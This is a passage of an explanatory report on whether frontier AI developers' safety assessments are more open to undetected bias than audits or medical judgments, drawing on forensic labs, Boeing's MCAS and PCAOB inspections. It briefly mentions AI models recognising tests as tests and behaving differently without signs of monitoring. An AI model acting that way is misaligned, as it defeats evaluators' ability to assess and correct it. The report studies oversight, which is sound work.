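# Expertise monopoly and missing external standards in AI safety assessment

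## The question, the terms and the argument

An expertise monopoly exists when one interested party employs or controls nearly everyone with both the evidence and the skill to judge a question. In AI safety, the concern is that the companies building the most capable AI models have such a monopoly on judging whether their own products are safe.

In accounting, by contrast, an auditor who signs a company's annual accounts states that the accounts follow rules that neither the auditor nor the company wrote. An accountant at another firm could repeat the work from the same ledgers and bank statements. In the United States, a public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, also inspects audit firms and can penalise them for bad audits. Similarly, a patient who doubts a diagnosis can consult a second doctor and the published trials of the treatment.

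On 1 September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend, as "low rather than very low", and the risk from automated AI research as low. The people who could check these ratings were the safety team's colleagues with access to the same internal records, the company's board, and any outsiders the company let in. One outsider was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, whose results on automated research were consistent with the rating. The threshold for automated research comes from Anthropic's own policy, the misalignment rating rests on an argument Anthropic had published the month before, and no outside body has defined "low".

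The question is whether this difference leaves a developer's conclusions more open to bias than an auditor's or a physician's, and makes the bias harder to catch.

### The basic terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The paper proposes outside audits of these companies, and several of its more than forty authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits.

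A safety assessment is a judgment of how likely a model or a company's practices are to cause serious harm, together with the evidence for that judgment. It can involve two kinds of work, which Brundage and colleagues call verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, such as a model's ability to write malicious software. Judging whether a measured ability makes a model too dangerous to release is harder than establishing whether a claim about computing power is true, and most of this report concerns judgments of the harder kind.

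A risk report is a developer's own published safety assessment of its models and practices. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the text, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company then publishes a version with some material removed.

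The final rating in such a report depends on many smaller judgments. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misalignment rests on eight main claims. The third is that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four claims support it, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and they draw on evidence such as experience with earlier models and the company's own alignment tests. Anyone who wants to check the rating has to check each grade and then how the grades combine. Four lines of evidence are stronger together than any one alone, but only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

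Information asymmetry means that one party to a judgment knows relevant things that the other cannot see. Here it has two parts, which call for different remedies.

*Hidden evidence* is data that outsiders cannot see, and it is the part of the problem that disclosure could fix. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best released one and said that it did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz, who reviews developers' safety documents at length, reports in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it would substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. Members of the public can read that score but cannot run the model. Mowshowitz could only list possible reasons for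 holding the model back, which were that Anthropic had specialised it for internal tasks, that it was too dangerous, or that a release would have sped up competitors.

Disclosure does not fix *scarce skill*, because outsiders who lack the skill could not interpret the data even if they had all of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made this point to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He thinks giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to the people who did the work. A person can also have one part without the other. A researcher who left a developer last year has the skill but no longer sees the evidence, while someone who reads a released model's answers at home has some evidence but may not know what it implies about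 the model's behaviour elsewhere.

An outside evaluator is an organisation that assesses a developer's models or practices and is not owned by that developer, however much or little it gets to see. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted parts of it before publication, but did neither.

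Motivated reasoning, finally, means reaching a wanted conclusion by weighing evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. Suppose a safety team runs a test a week before a launch. If the model fails, the team looks for faults in the test, finds one (most tests have some), fixes it and runs the test again. If the model passes, nobody looks for faults. An honest scientist could defend each step, but over many tests this procedure corrects false failures and leaves false passes in place. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing distinguishes sharply between error and fraud. Motivated reasoning fits neither category well, because the mistakes are unintentional but tend to favor the wanted conclusion.

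### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem in repair shops and doctors' surgeries. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* recounts how Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Buyers already know the quality of an ordinary good such as petrol, can learn that of a search good such as clothing by inspecting it before purchase, and discover that of an experience good such as wine only after purchase. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after use.

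The standard example is a car repair. A mechanic tells the owner that the gearbox needs replacing, replaces it, and the car runs. A far cheaper repair might also have worked, but the owner will never find out. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) trace the problem to knowledge that the expert has and the customer lacks. Before the sale, the expert can typically see what the customer needs, and afterwards the customer often still cannot tell what kind or quality of service the expert delivered. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe the resulting unease, which remains after the repair is done and paid for, because the customer may have paid for work that the expert never did or that the car never needed. Competition does not necessarily solve this problem. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*,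 modelled a competitive market in which customers cannot assess the service before or after the sale, and found that it has no equilibrium without fraud.

A safety assessment has much the same character for the customers, insurers and governments who rely on it. Suppose one team puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another team, with the same evidence, puts it at 5%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of a year without a catastrophe and the second implies 95%, so one such year favours the first estimate by a ratio of about 1.04 to 1, which is almost no information. It would take about 17 such years to shift the odds by a factor of two, but developers replace their models within months.

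The comparison is imperfect in two ways. A mechanic profits from finding too many faults in a car, whereas a developer with a launch date would profit from finding too few in its model. And the sellers the economists describe cheat knowingly, while the argument below requires only that people weigh evidence unevenly, even if they believe what they write.

### The argument in four premises

The argument uses four more terms. An *external standard* is a rule, method or measure for judging someone's work, where that person did not write the standard and cannot change it alone. A *peer check* is a review of the same evidence by a qualified person who does not share the first assessor's employer or stake in the result. *Room for bias* is the range of conclusions that an assessor could defend as reasonable on the same evidence. The *chance of detection* is the probability that someone notices a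 biased assessment and can show that it is biased.

1. Few people outside frontier AI developers have both the evidence and the skill to judge whether a frontier model is safe.
2. No external standard settles what counts as safe enough.
3. Interests sway judgment more where standards are loose.
4. People detect bias by comparing a judgment with later outcomes, with a standard, or with an independent second judgment, and all three comparisons are weak in the case of frontier AI.

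*Conclusion:* developers' safety assessments have more room for bias than audits or medical judgments have, and a lower chance that anyone will detect it.

The conclusion has two parts. Premises 2 and 3 support the part about assessors' room to choose a figure. If competent people could defend any figure from 0.1% to 5% using the same test results, an assessor who wants the answer to be 0.1% can reach it without breaking a rule. Premises 1 and 4 support the part about detection. Premise 2 also gives that part some support, because a missing standard is one of the three missing comparisons.

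The room an assessor has for judgment can vary separately from how easily others can detect error or bias. A weather forecaster uses a good deal of judgment, but the weather arrives the next day, so a habit of predicting too much sunshine soon shows. A clerk who applies an exact tariff to invoices has almost no room for judgment, but could misapply the tariff for years if nobody else reads the invoices. The worrying case is wide room combined with poor detection, because wide room itself makes bias harder to detect. If 0.1% lies within the defensible range for an estimate, a critic who shows that it is low has not shown that the assessor did anything improper. To demonstrate bias, the critic would need a long series of judgments that all fall at the same end of the range, and the evidence behind each.

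The argument depends on two unnumbered assumptions. The first is that developers have an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict in which the same company pursues capability, speed and market position while deciding whether its own systems are too risky to release, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. But auditors have interests too, since the company under audit usually pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Because both developers and auditors have interests, the argument has to rest on what keeps those interests in check.

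The argument needs the second assumption because the word "more" in the conclusion compares AI with other fields, while premises 1 and 2 concern only AI. If accounting rules turn out to leave wide discretion, or if doctors seldom learn that a diagnosis was wrong, the gap between AI and those fields shrinks even though nothing about AI has changed.

### What the argument leaves open

The four premises can all be true even if developers' staff are honest, as the team in the launch-week example is. Replacing that team with more scrupulous people would help less than it seems, because scrupulous people also check surprising results more closely than expected ones.

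The conclusion also does not imply that developers' ratings are false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepted the "low" rating for misalignment in Anthropic's next model in November, and in the same passage called such ratings "a function of vibes".

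A reader can accept a conclusion and still distrust how someone reached it, because bias makes the conclusion weaker evidence. Suppose assessors write "low" nine times in ten when the risk is low, and one time in ten when it isn't. A reader who began at even odds should be 90% confident that the risk is low after seeing that rating. If motivated reasoning raises the one time in ten to six in ten, the same rating justifies only 60% confidence, though it may be correct in both cases.

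It is also unclear which way the bias runs. A company has a commercial interest in reassuring results, but it may also gain something from a reputation for building formidable models, and people who joined its safety team because they feared AI may read an ambiguous result as alarming. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The change went against the company's obvious commercial interest, but that doesn't settle whether "low" was the right rating.

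## When one group holds both the evidence and the skill

Premise 1 depends on the overlap between the people who can see the evidence about a frontier model and the people with the skill to interpret it, so counting the skilled people isn't enough to settle it. Suppose 1,000 people could judge a certain model competently, 500 people can see the relevant evidence, and 200 people are in both groups. The developer has an expertise monopoly on the question if it employs 190 of those 200, even though 800 of the 1,000 skilled people work elsewhere.

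The definition doesn't specify what counts as controlling an expert. A company that gives an outsider access it can withdraw has partial control over that person, even without employing them, because it decides whether they see anything. Who can assess a model also depends on the question. Thousands of people can test whether a released chatbot will explain how to pick a lock, but hardly anyone outside the company can say how an unreleased model behaves when the company's engineers use it at work.

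Most expertise involves no monopoly of this kind. Few people can judge the design of a suspension bridge, but they work for many rival firms, universities and public bodies, and the bridge's owner can send the drawings to any of them. Licensing gives experts a monopoly over the right to practise, and the economist Roger Koppl objects to it in *Expert Failure* (2018) because it protects them from competition. But a patient who distrusts one licensed doctor can still take the same scans to another. Trade secrecy hides evidence that plenty of people could interpret. If a soft-drink company published its recipe, any competent food chemist could say whether the drink was safe. Publishing the evidence would help less with an expertise monopoly, because few outsiders could use it and many of them work for rival companies.

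### Koppl's theory and the crime laboratory

In *Public health and expert failure*, Koppl (2021) defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion. The expert need not know more than the buyer. For example, a baseball umpire may see no better than the players, but somebody has to call the ball fair or foul. Expert failure means bad advice. Koppl assumes that experts have the same mixed motives and limited understanding as everyone else, and that incentives skew even their honest errors. The likelihood of failure then depends mostly on whether the expert has competitors and whether the expert decides or only advises.

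| | Monopoly expert | Competing experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides | "Rule of experts", such as central bank monetary policy (highest chance of failure) | "Quasi-rule of experts", such as school vouchers |
| Non-expert decides | "Expert-dependent choice", such as religion under a theocratic state | "Self-rule or autonomy", such as *Consumer Reports* (lowest chance of failure) |

A frontier developer's safety assessment belongs in or near the top left cell. Company staff assess the model, company executives decide whether the assessment is adequate, and people who never bought anything from the company share the risk. Koppl adds that failure is more likely when the subject is complex, as it is here.

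Koppl developed much of the theory from forensic science. In *Organization economics explains many forensic science errors*, Koppl (2010) writes that American crime laboratories have a "twofold monopoly". Typically only one laboratory examines the evidence in a case, and normally only that laboratory interprets the results. Most of these laboratories belong to law enforcement agencies, which have a side in the case.

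*How to Cope With Monopoly Forensic Science* (Koppl, 2011) explains that a monopoly on testing and a monopoly on interpretation do different damage. A monopoly on testing lets evidence go missing from the file. If a laboratory tests one suspect's jacket for the victim's blood but not a second suspect's, every result in the file can be correct while the file as a whole points to the wrong man. A monopoly on interpretation matters when a result is ambiguous, because examiners must then rely on what they already expect and on which kind of mistake they consider worse. A second examiner with different expectations might read the same result differently, but most cases have only one examiner. Koppl holds that both problems arise even when examiners are conscientious and free of cognitive bias.

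In two Mississippi murder cases, the same two experts held both the evidence and the skill to interpret it. Koppl and Balko (2008), in *Forensic Science Needs Checks and Balances*, describe a pathologist, Steven Hayne, who had performed most of the state's autopsies for twenty years. He testified to doing between 1,200 and 1,800 a year, though the profession's association recommends no more than 325. In both cases Hayne did the autopsy and then called in a regular collaborator, who identified marks on the child's body as the defendant's bites. Juries convicted both men almost entirely on the pair's testimony. The men had served eighteen and fifteen years when another man confessed to both murders and a DNA match confirmed the confession.

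Koppl and Balko also describe an FBI analyst who for more than two years skipped the negative controls in DNA tests, the runs without a sample that reveal contaminated equipment. Colleagues suspected a lack of confidence rather than dishonesty. Because these cases were all eventually exposed, we can't use them to estimate how often monopoly laboratories err or whether competing laboratories err less. They are better evidence that errors can go undetected for years when nobody outside the laboratory repeats the work.

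A developer's safety team is in much the same position as the laboratory. The team chooses which tests to run on a model and says what the results mean.

### Rival experts and agreeable opinions

Koppl's main remedy is "rivalrous redundancy". Several laboratories would serve each jurisdiction, and a second laboratory would also test a random share of the evidence. Examiners wouldn't know which cases the second laboratory would retest, so they would have a reason to take care with all of them. Koppl and Balko also propose removing laboratories from police control, hiding irrelevant case details from examiners, separating analysis from interpretation, and giving poor defendants vouchers to hire their own experts.

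Koppl estimates that having two more examiners check each fingerprint match would save money. The extra examinations cost about $100, while jailing a wrongly convicted person for the average felony sentence of five years cost taxpayers about $100,000 at 2002 prices. If the extra examinations catch nearly every false match, they pay for themselves once about one match in a thousand is false, and Koppl and Balko put the true rate at eight in a thousand or more. The estimate assumes that examiners make mistakes independently, but one of Koppl and Balko's own cases casts doubt on that. After the 2004 Madrid train bombing, the FBI put three of its top examiners on a fingerprint and declared a "100 percent match" to Brandon Mayfield, an American. Spain's national police, who did not work for the FBI, matched the same print to another man, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

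One objection to rivalry is that experts may compete to please whoever hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, describes an experiment by Murrie and colleagues that supports this objection. The researchers gave forensic experts the same offender files, told some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had, and asked them to score the offenders on two standard risk scales. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above roughly 80% of the defence experts. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* offers several explanations for such allegiance, including a sense of belonging to a team and tunnel vision that makes the employer's evidence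 stand out.

Some of the bias may exist before experts are hired. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases and found that 9% would work for the defence but refuse the prosecution, while none would do the reverse. Those who favoured the defence were also the most opposed to the death penalty, so defence lawyers choose from experts who have partly selected themselves by their views.

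Koppl accepts that competition among sellers does little when there is only one buyer. In the Duke rape case, the district attorney persuaded a private DNA laboratory to withhold evidence that helped the defendants. The laboratory could have refused without much harm to its business, but nobody else was paying it for an opinion on that evidence. In Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Roger Koppl's Expert Failure* (2019), Koppl also mentions a British agency that asked for an expert opinion three times before it got one that suited its apparent interests. When a developer hires an outside evaluator to assess its model, the evaluator faces the same kind of buyer.

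Koppl and Cowan (2010), in *A Battle of Forensic Experts is not a Race to the Bottom*, reply that the buyers should be opponents, and they call for defendants to have a right to their own forensic expert. Koppl (2012), in *Leveraging Bias in Forensic Science*, gives the reasoning. Any relevant fact that has not yet come out in court helps one side or the other. If the two sides' interests are strongly opposed, the side it helps will want the jury to hear it and so will reveal it. The same is true of every other relevant fact, so the jury hears them all, even if both experts are biased and each volunteers only the facts that help their own side. The argument goes back to a 1986 model by Milgrom and Roberts, and *Cascading expert failure* cites later research in which full disclosure can still occur despite both the cost of producing evidence and a client who already leans towards one answer.

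This reply works well where the worry is concealment, as in the Duke case, but less well against slanted judgment. Murrie's experts all read the same file, so there was no hidden fact for an opponent to expose. Hearing one expert from each side would show a jury that the score is disputed, but not which score is right. *Battling to a Draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) found that a defence expert's rebuttal can neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence in jurors' minds, which helps if the match was false but does harm if it was true. *A Race to the Top* (Cowan, 2012) therefore calls for jurors to have a framework for evaluating expert testimony. Rivalry does not help at all if the experts all share a mistake, and in the symposium Koppl concedes having no scheme for detecting "massive expert error".

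Frontier AI poses a more basic obstacle to the argument, which assumes that whoever wants to reveal a fact also knows it. A rival company or a campaign group may badly want to expose a weakness in an unreleased model, but it has nothing to reveal until it can examine the model.

### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The usual way to get access is to give a public body the legal power to demand it. Koppl distrusts this approach because interested parties tend to capture such bodies. The American railroads, for instance, supported the 1887 law that created their regulator. The aviation industry is a more recent test. It has a strong safety record and a regulator that can ground aircraft.

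Aircraft manufacturers carry out some of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of new aircraft under a programme that Congress mandated, Good Morning America reported. At Boeing, "authorized representatives" do this work. They are Boeing employees who can confirm on the FAA's behalf that systems and designs comply with its requirements.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight control software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

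The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one authorized representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which became the core factors in both crashes. The representative did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. Boeing also had data from a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activation, a condition the pilot judged "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result, and no rule required it to.

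Boeing also influenced what the FAA examined. It failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a label that would have drawn closer scrutiny. This resembles the filtering in Koppl's laboratories. The FAA had the authority to ask about MCAS but depended on Boeing to tell it that the system needed attention.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the arrangement did not give Boeing's representatives adequate independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to balance certification work with oversight. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the agency was still short of engineering resources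 two years after the second crash.

People outside Boeing were able to judge its aircraft all along. The House staff documented cases in which the FAA's own specialists found a Boeing design potentially unsafe and FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's request. Once investigators obtained the records (the committee alone received an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others), outsiders worked out what had gone wrong in about eighteen months. Before the crashes, they had lacked the evidence, enough staff to look for it, and in some cases managers willing to back them. If a regulator with legal powers and decades of experience can lack these things, legal access to AI developers would not by itself end an expertise monopoly.

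### Who can examine a frontier model

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. AI research began moving into companies well before these models existed. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025), which uses a looser criterion, put industry's share of notable models at nearly 90% for 2024.

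Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. These figures are only a rough guide to who can assess a frontier model, because "industry" includes banks and carmakers, a doctorate in AI need not involve any work on safety, and some of the best assessors have no doctorate. A better measure would be the number of people who have tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, sorted by employer. The PhD figures suggest that companies hold a large share of the skill, but not nearly all of it.

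The evidence is much more concentrated than the skill. Anyone with an account can question a released model, but outsiders normally need the developer's permission to study a closed model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), read its training data, or test an unreleased version. A company's internal use of a model is even harder to examine, because much of the evidence is its employees' work with the model.

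### Outsiders who come close

Several groups have part of what an assessor needs. The table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Group | Evidence | Skill | Independence | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Partial, by agreement | High, in some fields higher than developers' | High | Good where they test before release |
| Non-profit evaluators | Partial, by agreement | High | Moderate, since they need to be let in again | Varies |
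| Former staff | Extensive but ageing | High | Varies | Poor after some months |
| Rival developers | Mostly released models | Highest | Low to moderate | Usually after release |
| Users of open-weight models | Full weights, but of different models | Varies | High | Three to seven months behind |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. Its staff do not work for a developer, and government specialists may know more about weapons than a company's specialists do. The institute mainly lacks evidence. It has relied on developers' agreement for access to unreleased models, and testing what a model can do reveals little about how a company's employees use it.

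Non-profit evaluators are the clearest exception to premise 1. METR used extensive non-public data to review Anthropic's assessment of automated research, so a few qualified outsiders had both the skill and much of the evidence, though Anthropic had chosen to give them access. For the misalignment section, METR relied solely on the internal version of the report, so its staff could check Anthropic's reasoning much better than the records behind it.

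Former staff know the internal evidence only up to their last day, and that knowledge soon becomes outdated because companies replace models within months. Contracts can also stop them from speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from those terms. Shares they still hold in the company, or a quarrel that led them to leave, may also bias what former staff say about it.

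Rival developers have the best-qualified staff, and in the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's publicly available models. This is the nearest thing in the industry to Koppl's rivalrous redundancy. Each company could test how the other's model behaved but could not inspect the other's training records or internal use. Their interests are also not as strongly opposed as Koppl and Cowan's argument requires. Each would gain customers if the other's model looked dangerous, but both would lose customers if the public concluded that all such models are dangerous.

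Anyone can download open-weight models, so outside researchers can examine their internals, retrain them and publish the results without permission. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a longer gap for cybersecurity. Both gaps are short enough for outsiders to keep their skills up to date. But Raschka compared open-weight models with closed models already on sale, so the gap to unreleased ones is larger, and researchers need further time to do their studies.

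Outsiders can also learn only a limited amount about a closed model by studying an open one. If the two have similar scores in writing malicious software, a study of the open model is reasonable evidence about how much help a criminal could get from the closed one. It is much weaker evidence about the closed model's aims, which depend on its own training. Two models with the same scores may behave quite differently when there are no signs of monitoring. Open models therefore weaken the monopoly more for questions about ability than about misalignment.

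"Monopoly" fits best for unreleased models, training data and internal use, where nearly everyone with both the evidence and the skill either works for the developer or has access at the developer's invitation. The word is too strong for the behaviour of released models, and no single company comes close to employing everyone who could assess frontier AI. American crime laboratories are a closer parallel. The country has many of them and plenty of capable examiners, but each laboratory, as Koppl and Balko put it, has a monopoly on the evidence it receives.

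## External standards and peer checks in accounting and medicine

A finance department knows more about its company's books than any outsider does, and a drug company knows more about its own trials. Crime laboratories and AI developers have the same advantage, but accountants and medical researchers have to meet external standards.

These standards come in four kinds. Rules for content define the words and numbers in a claim, so that investors can compare one company's "profit" with another's. Rules for method set how someone must reach the claim, ideally before anyone knows which answer the method will give. Records of outcomes show what happened afterwards. The fourth kind comes from bodies that inspect the checkers, since auditors can be careless too. These bodies' findings serve as an external standard because they measure the checkers' work and the checkers do not write them. The medical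 examples below include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States.

| Kind of standard | Accounting | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the claim | Rules on valuing a debt or recording a sale | Agreed definitions, such as what counts as a heart attack |
| Method | Auditing standards | Registered trials with outcomes named in advance |
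| Outcomes | Payments, write-offs, bankruptcies | Deaths, relapses, reports of side effects |
| Inspection of the checkers | Inspections of audit firms by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | FDA visits to hospitals that run trials |

Without a standard, peer checks often can't resolve a disagreement. If one cardiologist looks at a scan and recommends surgery while another recommends tablets, the patient learns that at least one of them is wrong but not which. A trial comparing surgery with tablets in similar patients could settle the matter. Standards need peer checks just as much. The FBI's DNA analyst who skipped the negative controls broke a clear rule, but nobody outside the laboratory was checking.

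### A doubtful debt, from estimate to inspection

Suppose a struggling retail chain owes a manufacturer $10 million and is three months late paying when the manufacturer's financial year ends. The manufacturer's finance director has to estimate how much the chain will never pay, and that amount comes off the year's profit. The director estimates $1 million. A larger figure would be embarrassing and might cost the director a bonus.

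The rule for this estimate comes from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose standards are recognised by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company must set aside what it expects to lose over the whole life of the debt, based on past losses, current conditions and reasonable forecasts. An older version let companies wait to record a loss until it was probable. Now the director can't put the loss at zero merely because the chain has not gone bankrupt yet. But the rule doesn't set a percentage, so the director still has some discretion over the estimate.

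The outside auditor follows a method rule, the PCAOB's standard on auditing estimates. The auditor would normally write to the retail chain to confirm that the debt exists. To test the director's $1 million estimate, the auditor can examine the company's calculation, make a separate estimate, or look at what happened after the year ended. Suppose the chain paid nothing in January or February, and the company's records show that customers this late have paid, on average, 70% of what they owed. That average suggests a loss of $3 million. The director has to explain why this customer is a better risk than other late payers, or raise the estimate. If the gap is big enough to matter to investors and the director won't change the estimate, the auditor can refuse to give the accounts a clean opinion, and the SEC generally does not accept accounts without one.

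Before the audit firm signs, a second partner who did not work on the audit reviews its main judgments. This partner has the same employer and shares in the same fees, so the review is not a peer check in the sense used here. A PCAOB inspection is closer to one. The inspectors may choose this audit and review the file on the retail chain's debt, mainly to see whether the auditor had enough evidence to accept the $1 million. If the auditor only asked the director and got a plausible explanation, according to the file, the inspectors can list the audit as deficient.

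Within a year or two, a customer with an overdue debt has either paid or not, and the company must write off what it lost. One bad estimate proves little. But if a company sets aside 10% of the overdue debt it is owed every year and loses 30% every year, anyone who reads several years of its accounts can see that it keeps underestimating its losses.

People use discretion at each of these steps, and experiments suggest that auditors use it in the client's favour where a rule is loose. Still, the process leaves a calculation, a letter from the customer, an audit file and a bank record relating to the director's estimate, and people with several different employers hold them.

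### What the audit inspectors find

Each year, the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Part I.A of its public report on each firm contains the most serious findings, which concern audits where, in the inspectors' view, the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

Jha (2026) reports in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* that inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025, and 23% of those audits had a Part I.A deficiency. The Big Four in the table are Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose clients make up about 80% of the market value of companies listed in the United States.

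| Audit firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, over 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates are high for an old profession, and they used to be higher. In March 2025 the PCAOB put the 2023 rate for all firms at 46%. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports an even higher rate for audits of brokerage firms, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025. These figures don't give the failure rate of audits in general, because the PCAOB warns in *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* that the audits it selects are not a representative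 sample of a firm's work.

A deficiency also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. If an auditor accepted the finance director's story without evidence, the audit would be deficient even if the retail chain later paid in full. The audit industry's Center for Audit Quality reports in its guide *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that, of 312 inspected audits in 2025, one led to a restatement, meaning that the company had to correct accounts it had already published. This is partly reassuring, but a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error, and errors are easier to miss in an audit with too little evidence.

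In a post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, asks whether the Big Four's rate fell to 8% because the firms improved or because the regulator became more lenient. Kramer puts the probability that the fall was due to chance alone at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. The report dates were also unusual. All four reports had the same date a year earlier, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks. Firms have 30 days to contest a draft, so the spread may mean that some of them persuaded the board to remove findings. Kramer admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

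The rate also fell steeply at small American firms, so favouritism towards the Big Four could not be the whole explanation. More lenient inspections of all firms, a different choice of audits to inspect, or better auditing would each fit the American figures. But in a survey by an international forum of audit regulators, the share of inspected audits with findings rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

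The PCAOB itself is in a weak position. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget, Kramer writes. The penalties the PCAOB imposed in audit cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. In 2026 the board proposed to drop a requirement that the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its chair also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments when deciding which clients and accounts to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could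 direct inspectors to the riskiest audits, but it would also give firms some influence over where inspectors look, as Boeing had over the aviation regulator.

The PCAOB still polices audit firms. It normally keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for twelve months, then publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. In September 2026 it published such criticisms from two earlier reports. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. That body would face the same political pressure as the PCAOB. But Kramer could at least question the 8% figure in public, because the PCAOB had published comparable figures for years.

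### Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and worked under detailed rules. Enron paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly half for consulting and other non-audit work.

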